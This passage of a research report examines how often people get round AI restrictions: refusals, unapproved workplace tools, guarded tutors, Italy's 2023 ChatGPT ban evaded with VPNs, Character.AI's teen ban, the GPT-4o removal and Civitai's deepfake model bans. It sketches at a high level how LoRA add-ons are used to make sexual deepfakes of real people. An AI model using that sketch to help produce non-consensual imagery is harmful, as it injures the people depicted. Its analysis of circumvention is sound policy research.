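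However, people who prefer another model's answer may not leave a service to get it. On Chatbot Arena, the other answer is already on the screen, so choosing it takes no extra effort. Someone who gets a refusal from an ordinary chatbot might reword the request, give up or open a rival, and the votes don't record which. Rewording would appear mainly in the longer conversations, which Pasch left out. Ethical refusals also made up only 2.7% of all answers, so a model could lose nearly every contest in which it refused and still satisfy the same person most of the time. Arena visitors are also unusual because they chose to come and compare models.

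The votes are more informative about people who already have a second chatbot open, since their situation is closer to the one on the website. Judging by the votes, these people would usually prefer the answer from the chatbot that doesn't refuse.

Some people consider content rules when they choose a service. When Awan and colleagues asked about the most frustrating limitation of AI chatbots, 26 of 170 answers (15.3%) were about censorship or needless refusals. Only made-up facts came up more often, in 38 answers. These counts are rough because the researchers sorted the answers without an independent check. Respondents also rated nine possible reasons for adopting each chatbot. For Grok, xAI's chatbot, content policy rated highest, with an average importance of 3.69 out of 5. Awan and colleagues take this to mean that Grok attracts people who find its rivals too restrictive, but the average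 comes from only 26 people.

In Zou's larger survey, 19.9% of users had used Grok in the past month, but only 1.8% used it as their main assistant. That is about one in eleven of Grok's users, compared with about two-thirds of ChatGPT's users who relied mainly on ChatGPT. This could be because people keep a permissive chatbot for requests their usual one refuses, or because they tried Grok out of curiosity or came across it on Musk's social network X, where it is built in.

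### Who stays with the default

A user whose request is refused needs only one other chatbot that will accept it, and can keep using their main assistant for everything else. The share of people who rely on several assistants therefore understates how many could get round a restriction. The four in five who have tried a second assistant are a better guide, though Zou's sample makes that figure somewhat high. Few users will lack alternatives, since the people Zou surveyed had heard of about six of the eight listed assistants on average.

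People's habit of accepting the default model also protects less than the ChatGPT menu figures suggest. Many people who never selected o3 probably didn't know what it was for, but someone whose request has just been refused knows what the current model won't do. Strong feelings can also lead people who seemed settled to leave. After OpenAI announced a deal with the US Department of Defense in early 2026, ChatGPT's daily uninstall rate tripled from the month before, according to EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share*. Most users evidently stayed. In EMARKETER's *Consumers’ preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT’s lead*, the share of recent AI users who preferred ChatGPT fell by 5.9 percentage points between February and July, but at 33.7% it remained well above Gemini's 18.2%.

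People are therefore most likely to stay with a default model when they aren't looking for anything it withholds. They include the casual user whose assistant came with the phone, and the person who starts by asking for help with homework and ends up writing about despair. Neither has any reason to look for another model, so a safeguard in the default will usually reach them. Developers, people who already use two chatbots, and anyone who wants a refused answer badly enough to try another model are much less likely to stay with the default.

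## How often do employees and students leave the AI tool they were given?

Employers and schools often choose an AI tool and its rules for their employees and students. This gives employees and students more reason than other users to open another chatbot, and they can do so just as easily.

In recent surveys, between a fifth and two-thirds of the workers counted had used AI tools without their employer's approval. Much of that range comes from the surveys asking different questions. There is less evidence on students. In one trial of guarded tutors, which withhold full answers, about one in seven students also used another chatbot, and the true share is probably higher.

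### What the workplace surveys asked

Shadow AI is the use at work of AI tools that the employer has not approved. Typically, an employee whose company provides one assistant opens a personal account with another, in a browser tab or on a phone that the company can't monitor. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper about finding unapproved AI tools on company computers, reports that Samsung banned generative AI for its staff in 2023 after discovering that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot.

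The most widely quoted recent figures come from Thomson Reuters' *Future of Professionals Report 2026* (2026), BlackFog (2026), Lenovo's *70% of Enterprise AI is Uncontrolled* and PagerDuty's *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026). LexisNexis has published a similar survey. All five companies sell products to employers.

| Survey | People counted | What they had done | Share | What the company sells |
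|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters | 1,816 professionals in law, tax, compliance and related fields, in 62 countries | Used tools their organisation hasn't sanctioned, in ways it can't see | 34% | AI tools for these professions |
| BlackFog | 2,000 employees of British and American companies with more than 500 staff | Used AI tools at work that their employer hasn't sanctioned | 49% | Protection against data leaks |
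| Lenovo | 6,000 employees of organisations with at least 1,000 staff, in 12 countries | Used AI beyond the IT department's oversight | "Up to one third" | Managed devices and security |
| PagerDuty | People who had used AI for work, from a sample of 1,250 office workers outside IT at companies with revenue of at least $500 million | Ever used an AI tool at work that they believed company policy did not allow | 66% | Software for managing digital operations |
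| LexisNexis | Professionals | Used generative AI without formal approval | 53% | Legal information and AI tools |

News reports have given PagerDuty's result as both 66% and 72%. PagerDuty's survey found 66% among all respondents who had used AI for work, 72% among those at companies with 1,500 or more employees, and 60% among those at smaller companies. Lee reports these figures correctly in DigitalToday, but the story's photo caption applies the 72% to office workers in general. The mistake is easy to make because PagerDuty's headline figures include another 72%, the share who think they understand AI for their job better than the team that manages it.

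Even the 66% covers only office workers who had used AI for work. BlackFog's 49%, by contrast, is a share of all respondents, 86% of whom used AI for work at least weekly. If all the unapproved use came from those weekly users, the rate among them would be 57%, much closer to PagerDuty's figure.

PagerDuty also asked whether people had ever used a forbidden tool, so someone who tried one once in 2024 counts the same as someone who uses one every day. But its respondents had to believe they were breaking a rule, while "unapproved" can simply mean that nobody had made a decision. In the LexisNexis survey, 28% said their organisation had no policy on generative AI and another 42% weren't sure whether it had one. Many of the 53% who used AI without formal approval may therefore have broken no rule.

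Companies that sell security or approved AI tools gain from high figures, and this is clearest in their headlines. Lenovo headlined its release with the claim that 70% of business AI is "uncontrolled", but nothing in the text supports that. The text reports that about 70% of employees used AI every week and up to a third operated beyond IT oversight. HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* gives the latter figure, from the same survey, as one-fifth to one-third. The best-known figure, 90%, is a share of companies rather than workers. Lichtenberg (2025), in *The 'shadow AI economy' is booming*, reports that an MIT project found employees using personal AI tools for work at over 90% of companies, while only 40% had bought official subscriptions. A company with a thousand employees could count towards the 90% if only a handful of them used personal tools. The project's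 evidence included interviews with representatives of 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders.

A much larger academic survey also found that rule-breaking was common. Melbourne Business School researchers worked on it with KPMG, which advises companies on AI, and the school's *Media and Events* page puts the sample at more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries. *Detecting Shadow AI* reports that 44% admitted to using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing when they used it. The 44% isn't purely a measure of shadow AI, because people can break company policy within an approved tool. But the violations included uploading sensitive company information to free public tools, according to the school's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*.

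The surveys suggest that between a fifth and a half of employees at large organisations use unapproved AI tools, and that most people who use AI for work may have knowingly used a forbidden tool at least once. The true figures could be higher, because people who hide their AI use from an employer may also hide it when surveyed.

These figures count people rather than uses and include people who had no approved tool to leave, so none of them is a displacement rate. In Lenovo's survey, 22% of AI users said their employer provided no AI tools. PagerDuty's survey comes closest to measuring displacement. In it, 44% said they had used AI to get round the limits of approved tools, though some of them may have done so within the approved tool.

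### Do approved tools replace unapproved ones?

If people use unapproved tools mainly because they have no approved one, a good approved tool should bring many of them back. BlackFog found that 63% of employees think it's acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if the company offers no approved option. But offering one may not be enough. In a survey covered by Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*, 52% of employees said their employer provided approved AI tools, but only 33% said the tools fully met their needs.

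Some people keep using AI even when their employer bans it entirely. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, eight of whom worked for companies that did not allow generative AI. Some of the eight admitted to using it secretly. They were unwilling to give up a productivity boost that mattered more to them than to sighted colleagues. In meetings, for example, finding a message in the chat could mean pressing a series of keys while everyone waited. One senior participant had "turned a blind eye" to colleagues' secret use and expected to do so again. Eight people are too few to show how common this is, but their accounts show that a ban can be hardest on people who meant no harm.

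Netskope, a security company, can see which AI accounts people use on the networks it monitors for its customers, so its figures don't depend on what people admit in surveys. According to TechCentral.ie's *Risky shadow AI use remains widespread* (2026), the share of AI users with personal accounts fell from 78% to 47% between October 2024 and October 2025, while the share with accounts managed by their organisation rose from 25% to 62%. The share who switched between the two kinds of account also rose, from 4% to 9%.

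The share of AI users with personal accounts fell from 78% to 47% in a year, but the number of people using AI tripled in the average organisation. If an organisation started with 100 AI users, 78 of them would have had personal accounts. A year later it would have had 300 AI users, 141 of them with personal accounts, which is almost twice as many. The falling share is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that approved tools replace unapproved ones.

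Help Net Security's *European AI adoption hits 99% with regulated data driving most policy violations* gives Netskope's figures for Europe, which allow this calculation to be done more carefully. The share of people at the monitored organisations who actively used AI rose from 35% to 65% in a year. Among these users, the share with personal accounts fell from 79% to 43%, the share with managed accounts rose from 28% to 72%, and the share using both rose from 7% to 15%. Multiplying each of these shares by the proportion of people using AI at the time converts it to a percentage of all staff.

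| Accounts used | Share of all staff a year earlier | Share of all staff now |
|---|---|---|
| Personal only | 25% | 18% |
| Both | 2% | 10% |
| Managed only | 7% | 37% |
| No active AI use | 65% | 35% |

The share of staff using a personal account was about 28% both at the start and a year later, even though managed accounts gained very many users. Many people apparently added an approved assistant to the one they already had, much as ordinary chatbot users tend to keep their first chatbot when they adopt a second.

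The approved tools may still have prevented a large increase in the use of personal accounts. If AI use had grown just as much without them and the mix of accounts had stayed the same, about 51% of staff would have been using personal accounts. But many of the new users may have started only because their employer gave them an account, in which case the approved tools prevented much less. Netskope's data can't distinguish between these explanations because there is no control group.

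Some of the fall in the personal share may be due to blocking rather than better tools. Netskope says that 90% of organisations now block some AI apps, and that the average organisation blocks ten. It calls these blocks very effective, because the average number of AI apps in use at an organisation rose only from six to eight while the number it tracks grew fivefold. But someone who finds an app blocked on a work laptop can use it on a phone, which Netskope would record as a success for the block. Half of the people in PagerDuty's survey had used personal devices to complete work tasks with AI. Netskope's figures may also overstate how much people use personal accounts for work, since some use them on work computers for private matters.

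A company could get a much better answer from a staggered rollout, in which it gives an approved assistant to a random half of its departments first and compares their use of other tools with that of the departments still waiting. The comparison would need to include personal devices, probably through an anonymous survey. Evidence of this kind is hard to find even in hospitals, where a leak could expose patients' records. *Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot* describes a children's hospital that launched its own chatbot in November 2023 so that staff could safely enter patient information, and reports that existing data on how hospital employees use such tools are sparse.

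### A plain chatbot and a guarded tutor in mathematics classes

A school has a different reason to restrict an AI model. It wants students to do the thinking themselves. The best-known evidence that this can work is a field experiment by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms at a large high school in Turkey took part in autumn 2023. Over four 90-minute sessions, they practised mathematics problems covering about 15% of the term's curriculum (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*).

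One group practised with only textbooks and notes. Another had laptops with GPT Base, a program that resembled ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which was prompted to give hints instead of answers. Both programs ran on GPT-4, so GPT Tutor's safeguard consisted only of its prompts.

During practice, the students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group, which had no access to AI, and those with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On a later exam without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the control group, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the control group. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students had used the plain chatbot as a "crutch".

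The guarded tutor avoided the harm, but it didn't produce the gain that seemed likely from the practice scores. A teacher who saw only those scores would have thought both tools were working very well.

Some AI tutors may do better than that. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial with 165 students in British secondary schools. An AI tutor called LearnLM drafted messages, and a team of 17 human tutors reviewed every message before students saw it. Students helped by LearnLM were 5.5 percentage points more likely to solve a new problem than those helped by a human tutor alone.

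Both trials tested tutors in classrooms, where students used the tools that the researchers provided, so they show how well a safeguard works when students stay with it. A student doing homework alone can ignore the tutor, and the Turkish results give some idea of how much that could lower scores. If 15% of a class switched to a plain chatbot and each of them scored 17% lower, the class average would fall by only about 2.5%. If half the class switched, it would fall by 8.5%. Because only the students who switched would do worse, a small fall in the average could hide large losses for a few students.

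### Students who look for answers elsewhere

In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026), Eastwood, Denny and colleagues counted how many students left an AI tutor with guardrails. They recruited students from an introductory programming course at a large American university in autumn 2025 and randomly assigned them to one of four tutors, all running on GPT-4o. Two were "Socratic" and could only ask guiding questions. The other two were "direct" and could give brief explanations but not write complete solutions. One tutor of each kind could also see the problem and the student's code. The students had a week to finish three short tasks.

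Of the 132 students in the final analysis, 20 (15%) said they had also used another chatbot. The rate was highest, at 23%, among those with the Socratic tutor that could see their work, and ranged from 9% to 15% in the other three groups. But the 23% was only seven people, and differences of this size would often arise by chance, so they don't show that stricter tutors drive more students to other chatbots. The other Socratic tutor was just as strict about answers, and a smaller share of its students used another chatbot.

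Most of those who left complained of inadequate guidance, and four said the tutor went in circles. One student called it "super rigid". These complaints are partly about quality, so a better tutor might keep some of the students without giving them the answers. Greater strictness did not clearly help learning either. When students were later asked to explain a bug they had fixed, 48% of those with the Socratic tutor that could see their work showed full understanding, compared with 67% of those with the direct tutor that could also see it. This difference was also not statistically significant.

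The 15% is probably too low for ordinary coursework. Eastwood and colleagues excluded students who never used the assigned tutor, which would include anyone who went straight to ChatGPT. The students had volunteered for extra credit, knew they were in a study and had instructions to use the tutor. The tasks were also easy enough that 128 of the 132 solved all three, so students had much less reason to look elsewhere than they would with a difficult assignment due at midnight.

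Teachers and students describe the same problem outside trials. In *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026), a university instructor recalls building a Socratic tutor for a course of about fifteen students. The instructor found it excellent for students willing to engage but useless for those who wanted the answer, because an unguarded model was "two browser tabs away". In the interviews for *Relying on LLMs* (2026), all the computer science students opposed restrictions on generating answers, and two said they would switch models if one refused. What people say they would do is weak evidence, but few students would find switching difficult.

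Students may also use a general chatbot openly. *Teaching Astronomy with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a course with its own tutor, AstroTutor, in which students could earn bonus points by documenting their use of AI. Among those who reported their use, 90% used ChatGPT and 80% used AstroTutor, so at least 70% used both. They mostly used AstroTutor for theory and ChatGPT for code. Students found that AstroTutor made fewer things up, but they liked the more direct answers from general models. These results show that a specialised tutor can be popular while students keep using a general chatbot. The course allowed them to use both, so the 90% doesn't measure circumvention.

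Others stay with the tutor but resist its guidance, and a count of students who switch to another chatbot would miss this kind of evasion. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) used software to classify behaviour in 500 conversations between students and AI tools. Students ignored the guidance in 49.0% of cases, reworded their questions to avoid it in 20.8%, and directly asked for answers in 18.3%. They also shifted from exploring ideas to extracting answers when assessments were due.

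One response is to let students turn the guardrails off. Kapoor, Denny and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails*, tried this in one lab of a large programming course, partly because they could not observe students who left for other models. The students' main reasons for turning the guardrails off were wanting help with the problems, time pressure, poor self-control and curiosity. Optional guardrails keep students on a service where teachers can see their activity, but don't prevent the loss of learning that comes from being given the answer.

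ChatGPT's Study Mode and Gemini's Guided Learning are optional in the same way. Both guide students with questions and hints, and students who tire of this can switch back to the ordinary chatbot within the same product. *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025) noted in October 2025 that researchers had yet to evaluate such modes systematically in live classrooms, so the share of students who abandon them is uncertain, but it could be large. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites surveys of science and engineering students in which 54% used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% used it as a shortcut to answers. Study modes mainly suit the students who use AI to support their reasoning, and those students may need them less.

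### Leaked data and lost learning

An employee who leaves an approved assistant and a student who leaves a guarded tutor may use the same chatbot, but the harm arises differently. Data leakage depends much more on where the text goes than on how the model answers. In BlackFog's survey, 34% of employees admitted to using free versions of tools their company had approved. The free version may use the same model and refuse the same requests, but the company loses the data protections of its own account. As with the game studio's unreleased script, the text stays private if the model runs on the employee's own computer.

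At work, a displaced use can therefore be far more harmful than the same use in the approved tool. An employee who pastes a customer list into the approved assistant may do no harm, while pasting it into a personal account could breach a contract or a privacy law. Even a low displacement rate can be expensive if a sensitive document leaves the organisation. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites an IBM study in which one organisation in five had suffered a breach because of shadow AI. Organisations with high levels of shadow AI paid $670,000 more per breach on average, though they may have had worse security in general.

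Netskope's traffic data suggest that leakage is growing more slowly than AI use. Detected violations of data policy doubled in a year to an average of 223 a month per organisation, while the number of prompts grew sixfold, so violations per prompt fell by about two-thirds. But half of the organisations had no enforceable data policies for AI apps, and Netskope thinks the true increase in violations was larger. Source code was the most common kind of data involved.

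How much learning a student loses by switching depends on how the new model answers and what she asks it to do. A mathematics exercise isn't confidential, so it matters little which company receives it. Switching between two AI tutors that both withhold answers may do no harm. If she runs an open-weight model at home and asks it to solve every problem, her data stays at home, but she could still do worse in the exam. A student who asks an ordinary chatbot only to explain a step she has already attempted probably loses much less than one who copies the solution.

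Employers can bring people back to the approved tool more easily than schools can. Staff rarely object to the data contract behind an approved assistant, so an employer can offer them the same model they use at home and keep the contract's protection. Schools can make their AI tutors less rigid and better informed about the work, but students who want the answer are objecting to the safeguard itself. The instructor whose AI tutor was two browser tabs away from an unguarded model changed the assessment instead. The course now ends with a one-to-one conversation in which students defend their work, so those who got their answers from a chatbot have to show they understand them.

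## Where do chatbot users go when a service restricts or excludes them?

A person shut out by a chatbot service has to find a way back in, go elsewhere or do without, whereas an employee who opens a personal chatbot can return to the approved one at any time. Italians lost access to ChatGPT when their country banned it in 2023, teenagers lost the ability to chat freely with Character.AI's characters in 2025, and people attached to GPT-4o lost it when OpenAI replaced it the same year. In Italy, many people looked for a way back in. There seem to be no published figures on how many Character.AI and GPT-4o users evaded the change, moved or stopped, so claims about where they went rest mostly on individual accounts.

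### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT because it saw no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train the model. OpenAI blocked users in Italy, then restored access on 28 April after responding to the authority's concerns. The block depended on where a user appeared to be, so users could get past it with a VPN, and guides to doing this soon appeared online.

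Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, examined whether Italy's ban affected software developers. They used the public records of more than 36,000 people on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared the change in Italy with the change in Austria, France and Spain over the same days. Because Easter was close, they used only four working days before the ban and four after.

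Italian developers' overall output didn't change significantly, but they closed fewer issues, which are bug reports or feature requests. The chance that a user closed one on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points, a large drop given the sample average of 1.4%. Less experienced developers became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. One possible reason is that ChatGPT often wrote faulty code at the time, and beginners had trouble spotting the mistakes.

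An earlier version of the paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported that output fell by about 50% in the first two working days. That figure covered only releases of finished software by developers who listed a company or other organisation on their profile. The 2024 paper supersedes that version and finds no general fall in output.

Both versions use data from other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the ban, and both show that people tried to get round the block. On the first working day, Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points higher than expected on Google's scale of relative interest, and over the week they averaged about 21 points higher. The number of people using the standard version of Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from, barely changed, but the number using its unlisted entry points,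 which are harder to block, rose by about 9.4%.

The searches faded within days, but evasion may have continued because a person only needs to find a VPN once. A circumvention rate can't be calculated from these figures because they cover everyone online in Italy, not just ChatGPT users.

Anyone who used a VPN reached the same ChatGPT, with the same weights and filters, so they evaded the ban without moving to another service. OpenAI still received their data, so for these users the ban did not reduce the harm that concerned the authority. The ban was probably more effective as pressure on the company, which had to address the authority's concerns before it could reopen the service.

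Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the whole four weeks. They measured developers' productivity by combining counts of projects started, changes made to code and changes proposed to other people's projects, and found that it fell.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub users | More than 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Countries compared with Italy | Austria, France and Spain | France and Portugal |
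| Time under the ban | Four working days | Four weeks |
| Overall output | No significant change | Down 6.4%, and down 8.7% in the first week |
| Less experienced developers | More output, and more of their changes accepted | Down 15.2% |

The two teams disagree most about beginners. One counted the newer half of accounts as less experienced and the other only the newest quarter, and they used different control countries and periods. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly measured whether a user was active on a given day, but they got similar results when they counted actions, so the choice of measure probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

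Both teams found measurable effects even though evasion was easy. Their averages include people who got round the block or had never used ChatGPT, so the effect on those who lost access was probably larger. Time spent setting up VPNs may also account for some of the lost output. Many organisations prohibit VPNs and Tor on their devices, so evasion was probably more common at home than at work.

Bonabi and colleagues estimated that productivity was about 8% lower in the first week of the block, not clearly different from normal in the second and third, and about 7% lower in the fourth. The estimates don't show the steady decline in the effect that should have appeared if more people had found a way round the block each week.

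Few Italians are likely to have moved to a rival chatbot during the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Google's chatbot, then called Bard, remained accessible. But according to Bonabi and colleagues, Bard was released in Europe in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024, both after the ban had ended.

Developers could still use GitHub Copilot, a paid coding assistant. To see whether they switched to it, Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in languages it didn't. Productivity fell by 5.2% in the supported languages and by 8.5% in the unsupported ones. Switching to Copilot would make the drop smaller in supported languages, but the difference is well within the margin of error, and the team found no evidence of substantial switching.

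Most Italian developers who didn't evade the block therefore probably went without a chatbot, although neither team could observe chatbot use. Users of a chatbot banned today would have many alternatives, so the Italian case is a poor guide to how many would now switch.

### Teenagers on Character.AI

Character.AI lets people chat with AI characters created by other users, such as video-game heroes and imitations of celebrities. In October 2025, it announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats with these characters. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that several lawsuits had accused the company of endangering children. *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that families had brought such lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI after teenagers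 became attached to chatbots and then had mental health crises or died by suicide.

Character.AI limited teenagers' chat time until the rule took effect on 25 November. Since then, under-18s have still been able to make videos, stories and streams with the characters, according to Australia's eSafety Commissioner. Character.AI said it would identify under-18s by combining its own age-estimation software with outside verification tools.

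The rule affected many of the service's most devoted users. In *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026) studied 4,172 members of Character.AI's official community on the chat platform Discord. Half of the most engaged users were aged 13 to 17, and 59% had created characters of their own. People who join a Discord community are unusually keen, so teenagers may make up a smaller share of Character.AI's more than 20 million monthly users.

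No one appears to have measured how many of these teenagers gave a false age, moved to another companion service or stopped using such services. The best available evidence comes from accounts on Reddit. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 3,930 posts about AI companions that an AI classifier judged likely to be by teenagers. The posts concern several services, including Character.AI, Replika and ChatGPT, and many are about outages or lost conversations rather than age rules.

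Teenagers who described losing access to a chatbot, or having it restricted, responded in different ways. One stopped using a platform that had restricted their account and asked for a face check, because they feared that hackers could get their data or that someone could identify them. Another copied old conversations into a second account to continue with the same characters. A third couldn't bear to wait for access to return and built a replacement with an AI coding tool. Another thought they could recreate a character on a different service, but that it wouldn't feel like the same companion. These reports show that teenagers can evade a restriction, find a replacement or stop using the service, but not how many do each.

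Some teenagers welcomed the rule. *Character.AI will offer interactive ‘Stories’ to kids instead of open-ended chat* quotes one who was angry about it but also happy because "my addiction might be over finally". Others were distressed, including one who cried for days, according to Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots*. These are early reactions, and teenagers who hoped to stop in November may since have found another chatbot.

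The company could use its records to count how many accounts lost open-ended chat and how many regained it by passing an age check. It could also count how many new accounts with adult ages appeared on the same devices soon afterwards, which would be a rough measure of evasion.

To find out where the others went, researchers would need a panel that records which apps and websites teenagers use, with their parents' consent. The 18-year-olds could serve as a control group, because they kept open-ended chat when 17-year-olds lost it. If 17-year-old Character.AI users started using rival companion apps more after 25 November but 18-year-old users did not, the difference would be a good estimate of how much use moved to those apps.

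KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026) reports that Character Technologies, which owns Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in October 2026. Court documents might make public how many users the service lost after the rule took effect, but they are unlikely to show where those users went. The company had other problems, so the bankruptcy isn't evidence that the rule drove people away. Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, writes that the bankruptcy would not have surprised anyone who had followed the company for a while.

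### GPT-4o and the #Keep4o protest

OpenAI restricted ChatGPT users' choice of model twice in 2025. In August it made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. In September it began testing a system that sends individual messages showing signs of distress to a stricter model, even if the user has selected another one.

This safety routing is unusual because the company switches the model while the user stays on the same service. Users might avoid the switch by wording a message so that it doesn't sound distressed, or by taking the conversation to another company's chatbot. There seem to be no public figures on how many people did either. Free users have not had this reason to leave since OpenAI ended automatic switching for them that December.

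Users protested the removal of GPT-4o under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o as a tool, usually for work, and about 27% described an emotional attachment to it. Both figures include the 6% of posts that expressed both. One creative professional called the sudden loss of the model a huge blow to business, while other users mourned it as a friend.

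Lai also looked for language about losing a choice. Of the posts that contained it, 27.7% also demanded rights, such as a right to consent or to have a say in how the service is run, compared with 14.9% of other posts. They were not significantly more likely to express grief or attachment. Of the posts that used strong words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% demanded rights.

This suggests that many people objected to having no choice as well as to losing the model. But only 31 posts used the strongest language, and people who were already angry may have chosen harsher words. The whole collection came from just 381 accounts, so it can't show how ChatGPT users generally felt.

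Lai found relatively few posts about moving to another service, although one user wondered whether it was time to get used to Gemini. Many people saw their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o. One believed that a character called Rui could not exist without that model. Other people see their companions as more portable. In a study by Jaime Banks that Lai cites, some users of the companion app Soulmate tried to recreate their companions elsewhere after it closed, and others grieved as if for a death.

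The small number of posts about leaving doesn't show that few people left. Someone who had already moved to Gemini had little reason to post under a hashtag asking OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back. OpenAI also restored the model for paying users within days, so anyone willing to pay could use it again without leaving ChatGPT.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in early 2026. There seem to be no public figures on how many of its remaining users cancelled their subscriptions, moved to a rival or accepted a newer model.

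### Do excluded users end up somewhere less safe?

One argument against excluding teenagers from a chatbot is that they will go to a worse one. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues more broadly against age verification and blanket bans, saying they protect children poorly and cut them off from useful tools. The narrower argument depends on how many teenagers switch services and whether the new ones are more harmful, and no one has measured either for Character.AI.

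The service they left may not have been very safe. In the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues collected, users of companion chatbots described sexual roleplay that continued after they had said they were underage. A teenager who moved from such a service to ChatGPT's teen version would probably be safer, because it refuses explicit sexual roleplay. However, OpenAI launched that version only in August 2026 (Slashdot, *OpenAI Faces Safety Scrutiny After Introducing 'ChatGPT For Teens'*, 2026), nine months after Character.AI's rule took effect. It also restricts romantic and sexual chats, so a teenager who wants an AI boyfriend is more likely to look for a companion site with few rules and no real age check, where the relative harm could well be above 1.

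How many users switch services probably depends on what they wanted from the chatbot. Someone who wants help with code can use almost any good model, but someone who has spent months with one character can't easily replace it and has a strong reason to try a false age or a second account before looking elsewhere. If many teenagers on Character.AI were this attached to a character, the effect of the rule depended more on how well the company checked ages than on what its rivals offered.

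The claim that many excluded users stop has somewhat better support, although most of it is indirect. When pornography sites restricted access, about a fifth of the viewing time on them stopped altogether, and roughly as much moved to other sites. Bonabi and colleagues found that productivity fell in Italy, which suggests that some developers went without ChatGPT even though a VPN would have restored it. Some teenagers on Character.AI probably stopped too, especially casual users, but they may have been at little risk anyway.

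Losing access to a chatbot can also harm people who don't move to a more dangerous service. Some of the people in Namvarpour and colleagues' collection used a companion to cope with mental health problems, and one described having a panic attack on waking to find the site unavailable. Advance notice and help finding other support could reduce this risk. Character.AI gave teenagers almost four weeks' notice, whereas GPT-4o disappeared for most users within about a day of OpenAI's announcement.

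## What happened when model-sharing sites banned sexual deepfake models?

There is little public evidence of where Character.AI's teenage users went, but image models are easier to track because people publish them on open websites, where researchers can count them. In May 2025 Civitai, the best-known site for sharing add-ons to image models, banned models made to depict real people. Some users had used these models to create sexual images of women without their consent. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 of the models. Within months, users had reuploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models of every kind.

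Most of the banned models therefore don't seem to have moved there. But these are counts of models, and there seem to be no figures on how many fake images people made before and after the ban.

### From the base model to the fake image

A sexual deepfake is a realistic fake sexual image or video of an identifiable person. Making one often starts with an open-weight image model, such as Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in 2022. Someone else then makes an add-on that teaches the model a particular person's likeness, usually a LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Training a LoRA leaves the base model's weights unchanged and adjusts only small extra matrices inserted into its layers, which takes far less computing power than retraining the whole model. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found that some makers had trained LoRAs on as few as 20 photographs.

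The maker uploads the add-on to a model-sharing site. Other people download it and run it with the base model on their own computers, where no company can filter their requests or see the results. Companies can only intervene before the download. A developer can make its model less suitable for making sexual deepfakes before releasing it, for example by leaving sexual images out of the training data, and a sharing site can refuse to host the add-on.

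For a long time, Civitai hosted many sexual deepfake models. Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 models that uploaders had labelled as depicting celebrities, which were downloaded a total of 14.9 million times between November 2022 and December 2024. The people labelled as celebrities included a woman with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Of the 2,083 deepfake models on Civitai and Hugging Face that the researchers examined more closely, 96% depicted women.

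Not all of these models were meant for sexual images, and few makers advertised that purpose. Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people on its site, but it allowed add-ons that could produce them as long as the sample images were acceptable. The rule therefore had no effect on what visitors made with those add-ons at home.

### How Civitai tightened its rules

Civitai first tried a narrower ban. In August 2024, it prohibited requests for depictions of real people in its marketplace, where users offer payment for a model or image they want. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, examined 4,847 requests posted between October 2023 and January 2025 and identified 323 for deepfakes. Such requests continued after the ban, and some were still on the site when the researchers wrote their paper. Users were evading the ban without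 leaving the site, and Civitai could have stopped much of this by enforcing its own rule.

Pressure from card payment processors led to larger changes. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that in April 2025 Civitai banned several kinds of extreme sexual content and depictions of self-harm. It still allowed models of real people, but made them harder to find and stopped their makers from earning money on them.

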